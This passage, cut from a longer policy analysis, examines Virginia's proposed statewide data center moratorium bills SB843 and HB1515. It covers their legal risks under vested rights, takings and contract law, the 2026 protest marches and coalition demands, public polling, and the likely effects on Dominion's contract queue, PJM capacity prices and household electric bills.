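|---|---|---|
| Patrons | Senators Perry and Roem, Democrats | Delegate Shin, Democrat |
| Local approvals | Rezonings, special exceptions, special use permits, site plans and plans of development | The same list, but only final approvals for a "new" data center |
| State permits | Barred at DEQ, the SCC and other agencies | Not affected |
| Power connections | Bars state approvals for distribution service, interconnection and on-site generation | Not affected, but filling pending requests ends the halt |
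| End date | July 1, 2030 | July 1, 2028, or earlier if utilities fill pending requests |
| Longest possible halt if passed in 2027 | Three years | One year, from the usual July 1 start |

The delay has halved the maximum length of the moratorium in HB1515. If legislators pass the bill in 2027 without changing its end date, the moratorium will last at most a year, about as long as Loudoun's local pause.

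The halt could end even sooner, depending on whose requests for power count. The bill's text refers to pending requests from "an electric utility customer that is a data center", which the legislative tracker BillTrack50 interprets as existing data center customers. On that reading, requests for unbuilt sites would not count, which would exclude most of Dominion's queue. The halt could then end once utilities had served the operating data centers that wanted more power. Shin probably did not intend this, since conservation groups promoted her bill as a response to the whole queue.

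Legislators often combine bills on the same subject, but HB1515 and SB843 would conflict. HB1515 would end the moratorium when utilities connected the data centers that were waiting, while SB843 would try to prevent some of those connections. A bill with both provisions could therefore keep its own moratorium from ending. SB843's fixed end date avoids this problem and makes clear when approvals can resume.

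### A 100 MW project at four stages

SB843 would affect a project very differently depending on how far along it was by July 1, 2027. The following example uses a 100 MW data center in Dominion's territory that would use diesel generators for backup power.

If the project still needed a rezoning, the halt would block it until July 2030. The board could hold a hearing and reject the request, but it could not approve it before then. A 100 MW project is just large enough to need the noise study that the Code of Virginia now requires, and nothing in the reported terms of SB843 would prevent the company from paying for one during the halt. Suppose the board approved the rezoning on the first possible day, staff took six months to approve the site plan, and construction took 18 months. The building would open in July 2032, even if power was available earlier.

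If the board had already rezoned the land but staff had not approved a site plan, the company would also have to wait until 2030. It would then need no further vote from elected officials, so it could start building sooner than a company that still needed a rezoning. A by-right project without a site plan would be in the same position. Either company might already have an air permit for its generators. Virginia's air rules generally give the holder 18 months to begin construction, so a permit issued in the spring of 2027 could lapse in late 2028. DEQ could not issue a new one during the halt, and it is unclear whether it could extend the old one, because an extension might count as an "other approval".

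Once the company had its site plan, the main obstacle would be the generator permit, which SB843 would prevent DEQ from issuing. The company might still be able to put up the building if the halt does not cover building permits, which local officials issue after they approve a site plan. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily says the bill would block building permits, but Potomac Local News does not include them in its more detailed list of what the bill would halt. The company would also need its stormwater registration before July.

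Even if the company could build, it would be taking a large risk. Batteries in a typical data center last only the minutes it takes the generators to start. A tenant training an AI model might accept an occasional interruption, but a bank would not. The company could install much larger batteries, which do not need an air permit, or leave the building empty until DEQ could act again.

The least certain case is a finished building that has its local approvals and generator permit but is still waiting for power. If Dominion needed only to complete an ordinary distribution connection that did not require SCC approval, the ban on state approvals might not affect the project. If the connection required a new transmission line, the result would depend on who else the line served. The SCC could probably approve a line that strengthened the regional grid, but perhaps not one that ended at the data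 center.

The company could not run the building on its emergency generators in the meantime, and SB843 would prevent DEQ from permitting gas turbines as a temporary supply. A finished 100 MW building could sit idle for up to three years under a law that its supporters describe as a pause on new approvals. Legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence that exempts any data center that had finished construction or received its final site plan before the halt began.

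### Vested rights

Developers in the later stages would probably argue that they had a vested right to finish. Virginia's vested rights statute protects a landowner from a later change to a zoning ordinance if three things are true:

- A government body has taken a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project.
- The landowner has relied on it in good faith.
- The landowner has taken on extensive obligations or spent substantial money while diligently pursuing the project.

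The statute lists government acts that can support a vested right, including a rezoning for a specific use or density, a special exception or use permit with conditions, and an approved site plan. The company that had not yet won its rezoning would have no vested right, however much it had paid for the land. The company with a rezoning specifically for a data center might have one if it had also spent heavily on design and site work. The companies with approved site plans would have a stronger claim.

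By-right developers have a weaker position than the term suggests. In *Board of Supervisors of Stafford County v. Crucible* (2009), a security training company had a letter from a county official confirming that the zoning allowed its planned training center. The county then changed the zoning, and the Supreme Court of Virginia ruled that the letter had not given the company a vested right. The court explained that a landowner has no property right in the continuation of existing zoning. The legislature has since added some final written decisions by zoning officials to the statute's list. A by-right developer worried about SB843 would have good reason to request such a decision well before July 2027 and start spending money on the project.

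The state could still argue that SB843 applies to a developer who met all three conditions. The vested rights statute protects against changes to a county's zoning ordinance, and SB843 would be a state law. The General Assembly also wrote the vested rights statute and can make exceptions to it. Another section of the code, which protects approved site plans from later local rules, already makes an exception for changes that state law requires.

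That answer is good but incomplete, because Virginia courts treat a vested right as property, which the constitution protects from the legislature as well as from counties. In *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Medical Structures* (1972), the state supreme court held that later legislation could not take away a permitted use from a developer who had a special use permit, had filed and pursued a site plan, and had spent substantial money. That case also concerned a county's zoning change, so it does not settle what the General Assembly may do. A court might avoid the question by interpreting SB843 as not applying to vested projects, since Virginia judges generally presume that a new law leaves existing rights alone unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

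The state could also argue that the halt only postpones the company's right to build. That argument would be more persuasive if the company's approvals outlasted the halt. A final site plan in Virginia is normally valid for at least five years, so if staff approved one in May 2025, it could expire as early as May 2030, weeks before the halt ended. The legislature extended local approvals after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the COVID-19 pandemic. Doing the same in SB843 would make the halt much easier to defend as a delay.

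Vested rights would help less with state permits. A rezoning gives a company the right to use its land for a data center, but the county cannot promise an air permit on DEQ's behalf. The company waiting for its generator permit could have a valid right to the building and still lose its case over the generators. The owner of a finished building would face a similar problem with the SCC.

### Takings and contracts

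A developer that could not overturn the moratorium might seek compensation from the state. The US Constitution requires compensation when government takes private property for public use, and Virginia's constitution extends that requirement to property the government damages. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough, even though the owner keeps the land.

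The closest precedent favors the state. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners challenged two moratoriums that together stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while a regional agency wrote a land use plan. They argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three and said courts should judge such bans individually, using a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Under that test, courts consider how much money the owner lost, how far the rule interfered with reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action was involved.

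SB843 would last 36 months, slightly longer than the Tahoe moratoriums, but it would restrict land much less. Owners could still farm their land, sell it, or build warehouses or homes where zoning allowed. Most owners of empty land would struggle to prove a large enough loss, as a simple calculation shows. Assume a site is worth $50 million to a company that can build a data center immediately, and that the company expects an 8 percent annual return.

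- Value of the same right three years later: $50 million ÷ 1.08³ = about $39.7 million
- Loss from the delay: about $10.3 million, or 21 percent

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk that demand for data centers falls before 2030. But courts have accepted much larger losses. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the US Supreme Court upheld a zoning ordinance that the owner said had cut the value of its land by three quarters.

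The owner of a finished building has a better case. It has spent nearly all the money, has few other uses for the building, and had every approval the law required when construction began. The state would reply that the halt did not cause the building's lack of power. For example, a project whose transmission line was not due until 2031 would lose nothing from a halt that ended in 2030, provided work on the line continued.

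The lack of a planning requirement could hurt the state in these cases. The Tahoe agency could point to the plan it was writing, and the court warned that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve special skepticism. A three-year halt, lasting until 2030, is easier to justify and looks less arbitrary if the law names an agency to study the grid, sets deadlines and explains how the work will lead to new rules.

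Contract claims would come mainly from companies that had agreements with utilities. A company in Dominion's GS-5 rate class may have posted collateral and promised a tenant an opening date. Both the federal and state constitutions forbid laws that impair contracts, but under *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), a court first asks whether the law substantially impairs the contract. If it does, the court can still uphold the law as an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant public purpose.

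Here too the state has the better argument in most cases. Electricity is one of the most heavily regulated industries, and companies that sign power contracts know the rules can change. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power and Light* (1983) to uphold a Kansas law that limited price increases under existing natural gas contracts. A customer's claim would be stronger if SB843 stopped a connection that Dominion was about to complete while the customer still had to make its minimum payments. Legislators could prevent that by suspending the payments too.

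Courts look more closely when a state changes its own contracts, such as the agreements companies sign to get the sales tax exemption. But those agreements cover sales tax, not building approvals or air permits, and the reported terms of SB843 do not change the exemption. The more practical risk is that a company could miss its investment and hiring targets because it was not allowed to build, though the state could extend the deadlines for meeting them.

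The industry will probably object most strongly to any change that affects projects already in development. The Data Center Coalition objected when Loudoun considered ending its exemption for unbuilt projects, even though those projects would only have needed to seek another approval. Under SB843, a similar project without a site plan could not get any approval for three years.

Perry and Roem could remove most of the legal risk by exempting every project that already had a rezoning. The moratorium would then stop much less construction, since developers may already hold enough rezoned land to keep building for years. A narrower exemption, for projects with approved site plans, would protect the companies with the strongest claims and still stop those that had only a rezoning, though some of the stopped companies would probably sue.

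## The marches for a statewide pause, October and November 2026

Opponents of data centers held eight marches for a statewide halt in October 2026. The CCAN Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, a regional environmental group, promoted the series as the March for a Moratorium. The first march was in Alexandria on October 10, three days before Senator Russet Perry released SB843. Marches followed in Winchester, Leesburg, Culpeper, Danville, Virginia Beach and Roanoke, and the last was in Richmond on October 24.

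Appalachian Voices, which also publicized the marches, called on state leaders to "establish safeguards to protect our communities before approving any more data centers." Its notice set no length for the pause and did not list the safeguards. Two other groups behind the campaign made similar demands. The Sierra Club seeks a pause until the state has comprehensive environmental requirements, and its petition, *Enough is Enough*, has 905 signatures toward a goal of 2,500. In *Act now*, the Virginia League of Conservation Voters asks that no more projects go forward until the state has strong laws.

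### Virginia Beach

The sponsors, CCAN Action Fund, the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter and Virginia LCV, scheduled the Virginia Beach march for the afternoon of Tuesday, October 20, at Town Center, the city's downtown district. In their notice, they invited residents, community organizations, advocates and elected leaders, and promised local speakers. They published the notice before the event, so it doesn't include the turnout.

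The sponsors said the industry's growth was out of control and already harming the region. They wanted Virginia to "slow down and figure out how to protect our communities" before approving more data centers. The campaign was most concerned about pressure on water supplies, dirtier air, higher electric bills and greater use of fossil fuels.

Virginia Beach already had a pause. Residents had packed council meetings for months before the council came out against large data centers in June, according to WTKR's *Virginia Beach City Council unanimously rejects future data centers*. But the pause does not cover neighboring cities such as Newport News, across the harbor, where a site near Fort Eustis had come up at an October 2025 meeting as a possible data center location, WTKR reported.

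### Roanoke and Richmond

More than 200 people rallied the next day in Roanoke's Grandin Village neighborhood, according to WFIR's *Hundreds rally in Grandin Village demanding statewide data center moratorium* (2026). They marched along Grandin Road, held a forum and watched a documentary, *Vs. Goliath*, at the local theater. Google was grading 312 acres in nearby Botetourt County for three buildings with almost 1 million square feet. It was also considering a campus at Wood Haven Technology Park in Roanoke County, and had until March 2027 to evaluate the site.

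The Roanoke marchers wanted an immediate freeze on approvals. A freeze might do little in Botetourt, where Google had already started work, but it could stop a project at Wood Haven before it was approved. SB843 would not take effect until July 2027, three months after Google's evaluation period ends, so the company would have some time to seek approvals before then.

Secrecy was a large part of the complaint. Andrea Midkiff, a Roanoke County resident, objected to nondisclosure agreements and to the small group of people who hold posts across the region's economic partnerships, local boards and technology projects. She also said the issue had united people of different politics. In the local race for Congress, Republican incumbent Ben Cline and his Democratic challenger, Beth Macy, both favored pausing new approvals until safeguards were in place. Members of Congress can't vote on state bills,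 but Delegate Sam Rasoul, a Roanoke Democrat who can, also backed a moratorium.

The final march, in Richmond, drew hundreds of people worried about energy costs and the environment, Nwoko reported. A July rally at the Capitol had drawn nearly 200, according to Henrico Citizen's *Henricoans among nearly 200 at Capitol Bell Tower rally*. The October crowd was probably larger, but "hundreds" is imprecise, and the two events are hard to compare because the October march ended a statewide series.

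Speakers at the July rally had pointed to a 25 percent rise in electricity rates for Henrico County's government and schools. The county had asked employees to turn off lights and close window blinds. Jennifer Corpus, an activist who helped residents fight several proposals in neighboring Hanover County, told the crowd that Hanover proved "people can be stronger than corporate money", as WTVR's *Virginians rally at Capitol* (2026) reported.

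### The Hanover coalition

On November 11, representatives of more than a dozen groups launched the Pause to Protect Coalition near the by-right data center under construction in Ashland, in Hanover County. *Virginia conservation groups launch “Pause to Protect” data center guardrail policy platform* (Radmacher, 2026) lists 14 members, including the three sponsors of the Virginia Beach march, the Piedmont Environmental Council, the Southern Environmental Law Center and the National Parks Conservation Association.

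Some of the groups had stood beside Governor Abigail Spanberger when she presented her plan in September. One member, the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, had praised that plan as historic. Heckt reported that Jay Ford, the foundation's Virginia policy manager, said it had not supported a moratorium in the last session and that he hoped Spanberger would notice the change. Its support for a moratorium may carry more weight with her than another demand from groups that have opposed the industry for years.

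Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center acknowledged that the SCC was already changing how data centers pay for power, but called that work slow and incomplete. Elena Schlossberg, who leads a residents' coalition in Prince William County, wanted the pause immediately. "We don't have six months, we don't have a year," she said. A law passed in the 2027 session would normally take effect more than seven months after she spoke.

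The groups described the pause in different ways. On its website, Pause to Protect Virginia, the coalition asks for a moratorium on approving new data centers. The demand in Radmacher's press release is for a halt to new construction, while Heckt reported one that also covered connections to the grid. The building behind the speakers in Ashland already had its approval, so a moratorium on approvals would not affect it, but a halt on connections could leave it without power.

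### The conditions for ending a pause

The coalition's website groups its conditions under five headings:

- **Communities:** full public hearings for larger projects, with no by-right approval; disclosure of each project's effects; faster noise rules; a new rule on light pollution; and standards to prevent blackouts.
- **Wallets:** protection for other customers from any increase in electricity costs related to data centers, and a review of the tax exemptions.
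- **Air:** a commitment to 100 percent clean energy, no on-site fossil fuel plants, clean backup power at new sites, and continuous public reporting of emissions.
- **Water:** priority for the public's needs, especially in droughts, and replacement of the water data centers use.
- **Land:** no harm to farmland, wetlands, forests or historic places; distance from schools and playgrounds; and payment to communities that host power lines and pipelines built mainly for data centers.

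The legislature could meet some of these conditions in one session, for example by banning secrecy agreements and by-right approval of large projects. Spanberger has proposed versions of both bans. According to Heckt, DEQ is studying how quietly data centers can operate and aims to make that noise level the standard for all of them.

Other conditions have no clear endpoint. The coalition wants to protect customers from the cost of new power lines and plants and from higher market prices, but Virginia does not control prices in the regional power market. Neither the website nor HB1515 names anyone to decide when the state has met the conditions.

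It is also unclear whether the pause would end when officials adopt the protections or when data centers comply with them. The website describes a moratorium lasting until decision makers "implement protections", which suggests adoption, but the press release describes one lasting until data centers "can meet specific environmental goals and standards", which suggests compliance. The difference is largest for clean energy, because legislators could pass a law in 2027 requiring data centers to commit to clean power, but utilities and developers might need many years to supply it.

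SB843's moratorium would end on July 1, 2030, even if the state had adopted none of these protections. HB1515's would end by July 1, 2028. The coalition's pause could be shorter than SB843's if legislators acted quickly, or it could last indefinitely if one chamber refused to pass the new rules. An indefinite halt would also be harder to defend in court, because *Tahoe-Sierra*, the case that most helps the state, concerned temporary moratoriums.

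Legislators could combine the two approaches by ending the halt once DEQ and the SCC had adopted specific rules, or in July 2030 at the latest. Developers would then have a reason to support the rules, and residents would know that the halt could end even if the rules had not been adopted.

### What Virginians told pollsters

The marchers were a small, committed group among Virginia's almost 9 million people, so polls are a better guide to general opinion. The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University asked about data centers in the winter and summer of 2026 (*Commonwealth Polls*, 2026). Between those two polls, The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School ran a survey, which Halper, Clement and colleagues reported in detail in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*.

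Advocacy groups paid for the other polls in the table. Three sponsors belong to the Pause to Protect Coalition, and they published their results in CCAN Action Fund's *New Polling on Virginians Views of Data Centers and Rising Energy Costs*, Clean Virginia's *New Poll Finds Strong Majority of Virginians Oppose Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) and Virginia LCV's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Majority of Virginians Want More Oversight and Controls* (2026). The fourth sponsor, Stand.earth, is an environmental group that campaigns against fossil-fueled computing, and it published its results in *Memo* (2026).

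| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Strategy Group for CCAN Action Fund | December 4–7, 2025 | 800 likely voters | Do more to limit data centers, or keep supporting their growth | 68% limit, 30% support |
| Wilder School | Winter 2026 | Registered voters | Allow growth if companies add power or cut use at peak times, or set stronger limits until there is enough power | 46% allow, 41% limit |
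| Washington Post and Schar School | March 26–31, 2026 | 1,101 registered voters | Comfort with a new data center in the community | 35% comfortable |
| Hart Research for Clean Virginia | Released April 2, 2026 | 600 likely voters | Current tax exemption | 65% oppose, 11% favor |
| Morning Consult for Stand.earth | April 2026 | 801 registered voters | Sales tax exemption | 80% oppose |
| Public Policy Polling for Virginia LCV | June 18–19, 2026 | 687 registered voters | Pause construction if lawmakers study what protections are needed | 71% agree |
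| Wilder School | June 22–July 6, 2026 | 804 adults | Sales tax exemption as an incentive | 72% oppose |

Opposition to nearby data centers has grown quickly. In the Post's 2023 poll, 69 percent of voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, almost twice the share in 2026. Among Democrats, that share fell 44 points, to 28 percent. In Virginia LCV's poll, 65 percent opposed a large data center where they lived.

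Comments to the Virginia House of Delegates on HB1515 included both local objections to data centers and calls to stop them across the state. One Goochland resident asked only that the county keep data centers out of its West Creek area, while another asked delegates to vote for the statewide moratorium.

In the Wilder School's earlier poll, 46 percent said Virginia should allow more data centers and 39 percent opposed expansion. Voters were again closely divided a year later, but the new question offered different choices, so the two polls can't be compared to show a trend. The 41 percent who wanted stronger limits until there was enough power are the closest any university poll came to measuring support for a halt, though some of those voters may have wanted less than a halt.

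Virginia LCV's poll, in which 71 percent supported a pause, is the best evidence of majority support, but the question, as the group reported it, made a pause easy to accept. It tied the pause to a study that would protect customers and the environment, and did not say how long the pause would last. In the same poll, 51 percent wanted new rules immediately, while 31 percent preferred a six-month study. Many supporters of a pause may therefore have wanted the rules more than the delay.

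CCAN Action Fund's poll presented an argument for each side, including the industry's 74,000 jobs. But the statement that 68 percent favored combined several claims about jobs, costs and pollution, and called for lawmakers to limit data centers, not to stop approving them. The group's *92% of Virginians Say Lawmakers Must Do More* also overstated one result, reporting that 92 percent believed lawmakers were failing to manage the industry's growth when the poll found that 92 percent wanted them to do more.

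None of these results concerns a three-year halt on approvals, so support for SB843 itself remains uncertain. Together, the results suggest that most Virginians want much tighter rules and that a short pause tied to those rules could be popular.

Public opinion on tax breaks is much clearer. Polls with different sponsors and wording all found large majorities against them. VCU News' *Voters question Virginia’s direction and oppose sales tax exemption for data centers* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Democrats, 69 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of independents opposed the sales tax exemption in the Wilder School's summer poll. Clean Virginia's *Hart Research Data Center Tax Break Polling* (2026) shows the weakest opposition among Republicans, at 57 percent.

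Stand.earth exaggerated the drop in support for the exemption by comparing answers to two different questions in the Post's polls. It reported a fall from 61 percent in 2023 to 26 percent in 2026. On the question the Post repeated, about tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs, support fell from 61 to 37 percent. The coalition is more cautious than the public about the exemption, asking lawmakers on its website only to "explore changes" to it.

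### Virginians who welcome data centers

David Spahr, a retiree who has lived in Ashburn for three decades, told the Post that data centers bring in revenue and keep his taxes from rising. He called their effect "generally positive." Among voters polled, 56 percent said data centers help create jobs, and more saw a benefit to the local economy than saw harm. In the Wilder School's earlier poll, people with incomes under $35,000 were more likely than higher earners to support expansion.

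Even in Loudoun, which had cut property taxes by 30 percent over ten years, few voters shared Spahr's view of taxes. About half said data centers helped fund the local government, but only a quarter said they helped property tax rates. The Post interviewed just 160 Loudoun voters, so each figure could be off by 8 points or more.

Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition responded to the Hanover gathering by saying that many local governments, business leaders and labor unions also oppose a statewide moratorium. She speaks for the industry, so her statement is weak evidence of what unions think. Building trades benefit from more construction, and the state's largest electrical workers' union defended the tax exemption in 2026, but a union could do that and still accept a temporary pause. Former Governor Glenn Youngkin called himself "a big advocate for data centers" in 2025, citing investment,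 tax revenue and well-paid jobs, but argued that local communities should decide where the centers go.

Some voters' objections also depend on how a data center operates. In Stand.earth's poll, 52 percent said they would be more likely to support a data center in their community if it ran entirely on renewable energy, with no diesel generators. Virginia LCV found that 54 percent would be more likely to support a project required to use clean energy and protect water and land. Those answers fit a pause that ends with new rules better than a permanent ban.

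## What a three-year halt would change

Supporters say a halt would protect households from rising electric bills and give the state time to deal with water use, noise and pollution. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition replied in November 2026 that states that look "closed for business" risk losing investment, jobs and tax revenue to their neighbors, Heckt reported. Both predictions depend on a halt soon reducing construction, but companies have already signed contracts with Dominion for several times the power its data centers now use. A halt on new approvals would leave many of those projects unaffected.

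### The projects already under contract

Data centers served by Dominion drew about 4,000 MW at the hour of peak demand in 2025, according to a letter to PJM (Blackwell, 2026). By late October 2026, the utility had 54,900 MW of data center capacity at some stage of contracting, according to *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (DiGangi, 2026). *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026) took its larger figure from a February filing. The 70,000 MW is nearly three times the record peak for all of Dominion's customers, 24,678 MW, but it probably includes companies that have asked for power without signing a contract.

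Most of the contracted projects are tentative too. Dominion signs three contracts in sequence with a data center company, and the first commits the data center company to very little.

| Contract | What the company commits to | Capacity in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter | A $250,000 deposit toward a study, after which it may walk away | 30,100 MW |
| Construction letter | Repaying what Dominion has spent if it cancels | 7,100 MW |
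| Electric service agreement | Collateral and a rate contract, signed before the power comes on | 9,800 MW |

Dominion reserves power for a project once a construction letter is signed. Blackwell wrote that the construction letters and service agreements, which total 16,900 MW, support Dominion's forecast through 2045. The forecast has data centers using 16,600 MW by 2046, so he seems to be treating contracted capacity as equal to actual demand, although his own letter stresses that the two differ. In 2025, customers used 4,000 MW of the 9,800 MW in their service agreements, or 41 percent.

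Data centers should use more of their contracted power as new buildings fill with servers, so 41 percent is a low estimate of the eventual share. The calculation below also uses an assumed share of 60 percent.

- Average growth in Dominion's forecast: (16,600 − 4,000) ÷ 21 years = 600 MW a year
- Room for growth at 41 percent: 16,900 × 0.41 − 4,000 = about 2,900 MW, or 5 years
- Room for growth at 60 percent: 16,900 × 0.60 − 4,000 = about 6,100 MW, or 10 years

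Growth could be faster. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that Dominion expects demand in its territory to rise 5.4 percent a year for a decade. Applied to the record peak, that is about 1,300 MW in the first year, mostly from data centers. The next table shows when the contracts would run out under each assumption, counting from mid-2025. Its last column assumes that SB843 would also stop Dominion from connecting approved projects, which would leave only the 12,000 MW that had service agreements in October 2026.

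| Share of capacity used, and yearly growth | Halt on approvals only | Halt on approvals and connections |
|---|---|---|
| 41 percent, 600 MW | 2030 | At once, in July 2027 |
| 41 percent, 1,300 MW | Late 2027 | At once, in July 2027 |
| 60 percent, 600 MW | 2035 | Late 2030 |
| 60 percent, 1,300 MW | Early 2030 | End of 2027 |

The late 2027 date for a halt on approvals is the least plausible in that column because it assumes fast growth but also buildings that never fill up, even though filling them would produce part of that growth. The other dates run from 2030 to 2035, so a halt on approvals alone would probably have little effect on electricity demand before the halt ended in July 2030. The effect would come afterward, when projects that would have won approval between 2027 and 2030 failed to open on time.

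A cruder estimate gives a similar answer. Service agreements covered 8,800 MW in December 2024, according to Utility Dive, and over 12,000 MW by October 2026, an increase of about 1,750 MW a year. At that pace, the 7,100 MW under construction letters in July 2025 would take about four years to move to service agreements, the last contract stage.

These dates could move back because developers have kept signing contracts since July 2025 and would have until July 2027 to win more approvals. They could also come sooner, because SB843 would stop projects without final county approval even if they have contracts with Dominion. Some of those projects may already have construction letters. A company must control its site and submit an engineered site plan to get an engineering letter, but Blackwell gives no count of the projects that have final county approval.

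A halt could also shorten Dominion's queue. After Dominion finishes its engineering study, the developer has 90 days to request a construction letter and another 90 to sign it, or Dominion cancels the project. During a halt, a developer without local approval would have to promise to repay what Dominion spends to serve a building that no county could approve until 2030, or lose its place. Some speculators would presumably drop out, which is part of what conservation groups wanted from HB1515. But the largest companies could afford to wait, and Blackwell reported in 2025 that seven of Dominion's 54 data center customers accounted for 72 percent of demand.

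### If the halt reached power connections

The uncertain wording on connections matters more to electricity demand than anything else in SB843. Under a strict reading, buildings that already have power could keep filling up, but projects with construction letters would have to wait. Households would see any benefit years earlier, and the waiting companies would lose much more.

Dominion's other customers might also bear some of the cost of a halt. The utility builds substations and lines for data centers in advance, and a company that cancels its project must repay that money. A company delayed by the state would not have canceled, so the SCC might have to decide who pays for equipment that sits idle for three years. Data centers already buy more than a quarter of the power Dominion sells in Virginia, according to S&P Global (2025). If Dominion has built for growth that the state then postpones,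 it will have fewer sales than it planned for over which to spread the cost.

### Capacity prices

Supporters of a halt are right that data centers have raised the price of power across the region. The clearest evidence comes from PJM's capacity auctions, which pay the owners of power plants to be available in a future year. Utilities buy that capacity for their customers. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. In each of the three auctions since, the price has reached a cap that PJM set to limit the increase, at between $325 and $334.

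PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that in the July 2026 auction the region bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability target. This means thinner reserves and a higher risk of shortages, though not certain blackouts. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 MW. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes the weak response partly to investors' doubts about how much data center demand will appear, and partly to PJM's frequent talk of changing the rules.

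Joseph Bowring heads Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets. He attributed $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Their share over four auctions was 46 percent. In the auction before July's, held in December 2025, he attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported. PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so customers pay for expected data centers whether or not they open.

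A lower demand forecast could lower prices before any building was canceled, which seems to help the case for a halt. The effect would be slow, however, because Dominion builds its forecast from metered use and checks it against signed contracts, and a halt on local approvals would change neither at first. The region is also so short of supply that a modest cut in the forecast might shrink the shortage but leave the price at the cap.

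Virginia is also only part of the problem. PJM says data center demand across its territory could grow by 70,000 MW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Dominion forecasts an increase of 12,600 MW over a longer period.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the grid and the AI industry, argues in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) that the price increases are mainly due to the way PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. It estimates that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. This argument is compatible with Bowring's. He compares what the auctions cost with what they would have cost under the same rules without data centers, while SemiAnalysis makes the comparison with the same demand under better rules.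 Prices could have risen much less either without data centers or with better rules.

Bowring wants rules that would make data centers arrange their own power supply, or buy it in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, so that other customers no longer pay for uncertain forecasts. In November 2026, he and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Removing them would affect capacity prices more directly than a moratorium would, but Virginia cannot order it.

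### Household bills

Capacity is still a fairly small part of what power costs. Through the capacity market alone, existing and expected data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price from January through July 2026. That was 9 percent of the total price, Utility Dive (2026) reported. It would add about $10 a month to the bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or one megawatt-hour, if its utility bought all its power at the average wholesale price. Dominion owns over 20,000 MW of power plants and earns the auction price on the capacity they supply, which shields its customers from part of the increase.

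The 9 percent is a low estimate of the industry's effect because it leaves out data centers' effect on energy prices and transmission costs. Energy made up 63.5 percent of wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, and energy costs rose by 47.7 percent from a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). Data centers' steady demand must have contributed, but fuel prices and weather also affect energy costs, and the monitor cautions that even the capacity increase was not all due to data centers.

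Virginia's own recent increases have several causes, and a halt would not undo most of them:

- **Base rates:** the $11.24 monthly increase in 2026 was partly due to costlier materials and labor.
- **Fuel:** on September 29, 2026, the SCC let Dominion recover $1 billion in past fuel costs by issuing bonds, as Locke (2026), in *Regulators approved Dominion Energy's plan to recover $1B in fuel costs*, reported. Customers will repay the bonds over time, with interest, according to Paullin (2026), in *Virginia regulators approve Dominion’s fuel cost recovery, securitization*.
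- **Carbon permits:** Dominion wants to recover about $1.18 billion for the permits it must buy now that Virginia has rejoined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. This could add up to $13 a month, according to Heckt (2026), in *Dominion asks SCC to recoup RGGI costs from customers*.

The fuel request followed a period of high prices and a January winter storm that raised energy use, according to the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism's *Dominion ratepayers on the hook again as give turns into take*. Dominion has already burned that fuel, but slower data center growth could reduce future purchases of fuel and carbon permits. The size of the reduction depends on which plants Dominion would run less.

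The advocacy group Clean Virginia points to the total household electric bill. Bacigalupo (2026), in *Virginia electric bills are on track to rank among the five highest*, used federal data to show that Virginia's bills were among the fastest-rising in the country. The ranking is good evidence of pressure on households but not of its cause, since a bill also reflects how much electricity a household uses.

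A halt would matter more for plants that Dominion has not yet built. The long-range plan it filed on October 15, 2026, includes nearly 9,000 MW of new gas plants, more than the capacity of its current gas fleet in Virginia (Marcellus Drilling News, *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown*, 2026). Dominion projects in the plan that bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years as data center demand grows (Locke, *Data center demand surges*, 2026). Once Dominion builds a plant, customers pay for it for decades. Three years without new approvals would give the SCC better information about which of these plants the state needs, provided the commission used the time to reconsider the plan. Dominion would probably answer that its signed contracts already justify the plants.

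The industry replies that data centers cover their own costs. Dominion's chief financial officer, Steven Ridge, told investors in May that the company's rules for large customers protect other customers from cost shifts, according to MarketBeat (2026). That is largely true for equipment that serves one data center, and an August order strengthened the protection by assigning the transmission costs of such equipment directly. The SCC left open whether data centers should also pay for lines farther up the network, according to *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* (DiGangi, 2026). None of these rules addresses the regional shortage.

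### Water, air and land

The local effects are easier to attribute to data centers than a monthly bill is, but JLARC's water figures for 2023 varied so much from building to building that a statewide average is a poor guide to how much water a halt would save. Stopping a building that uses evaporative cooling could save hundreds of millions of gallons a year, but a building with a closed loop might use no more water than an office block. Heckt reported that DEQ planned to publish its study in November on water scarcity areas east of Interstate 95. A rule based on that study could protect the aquifer without stopping data centers that hardly use it.

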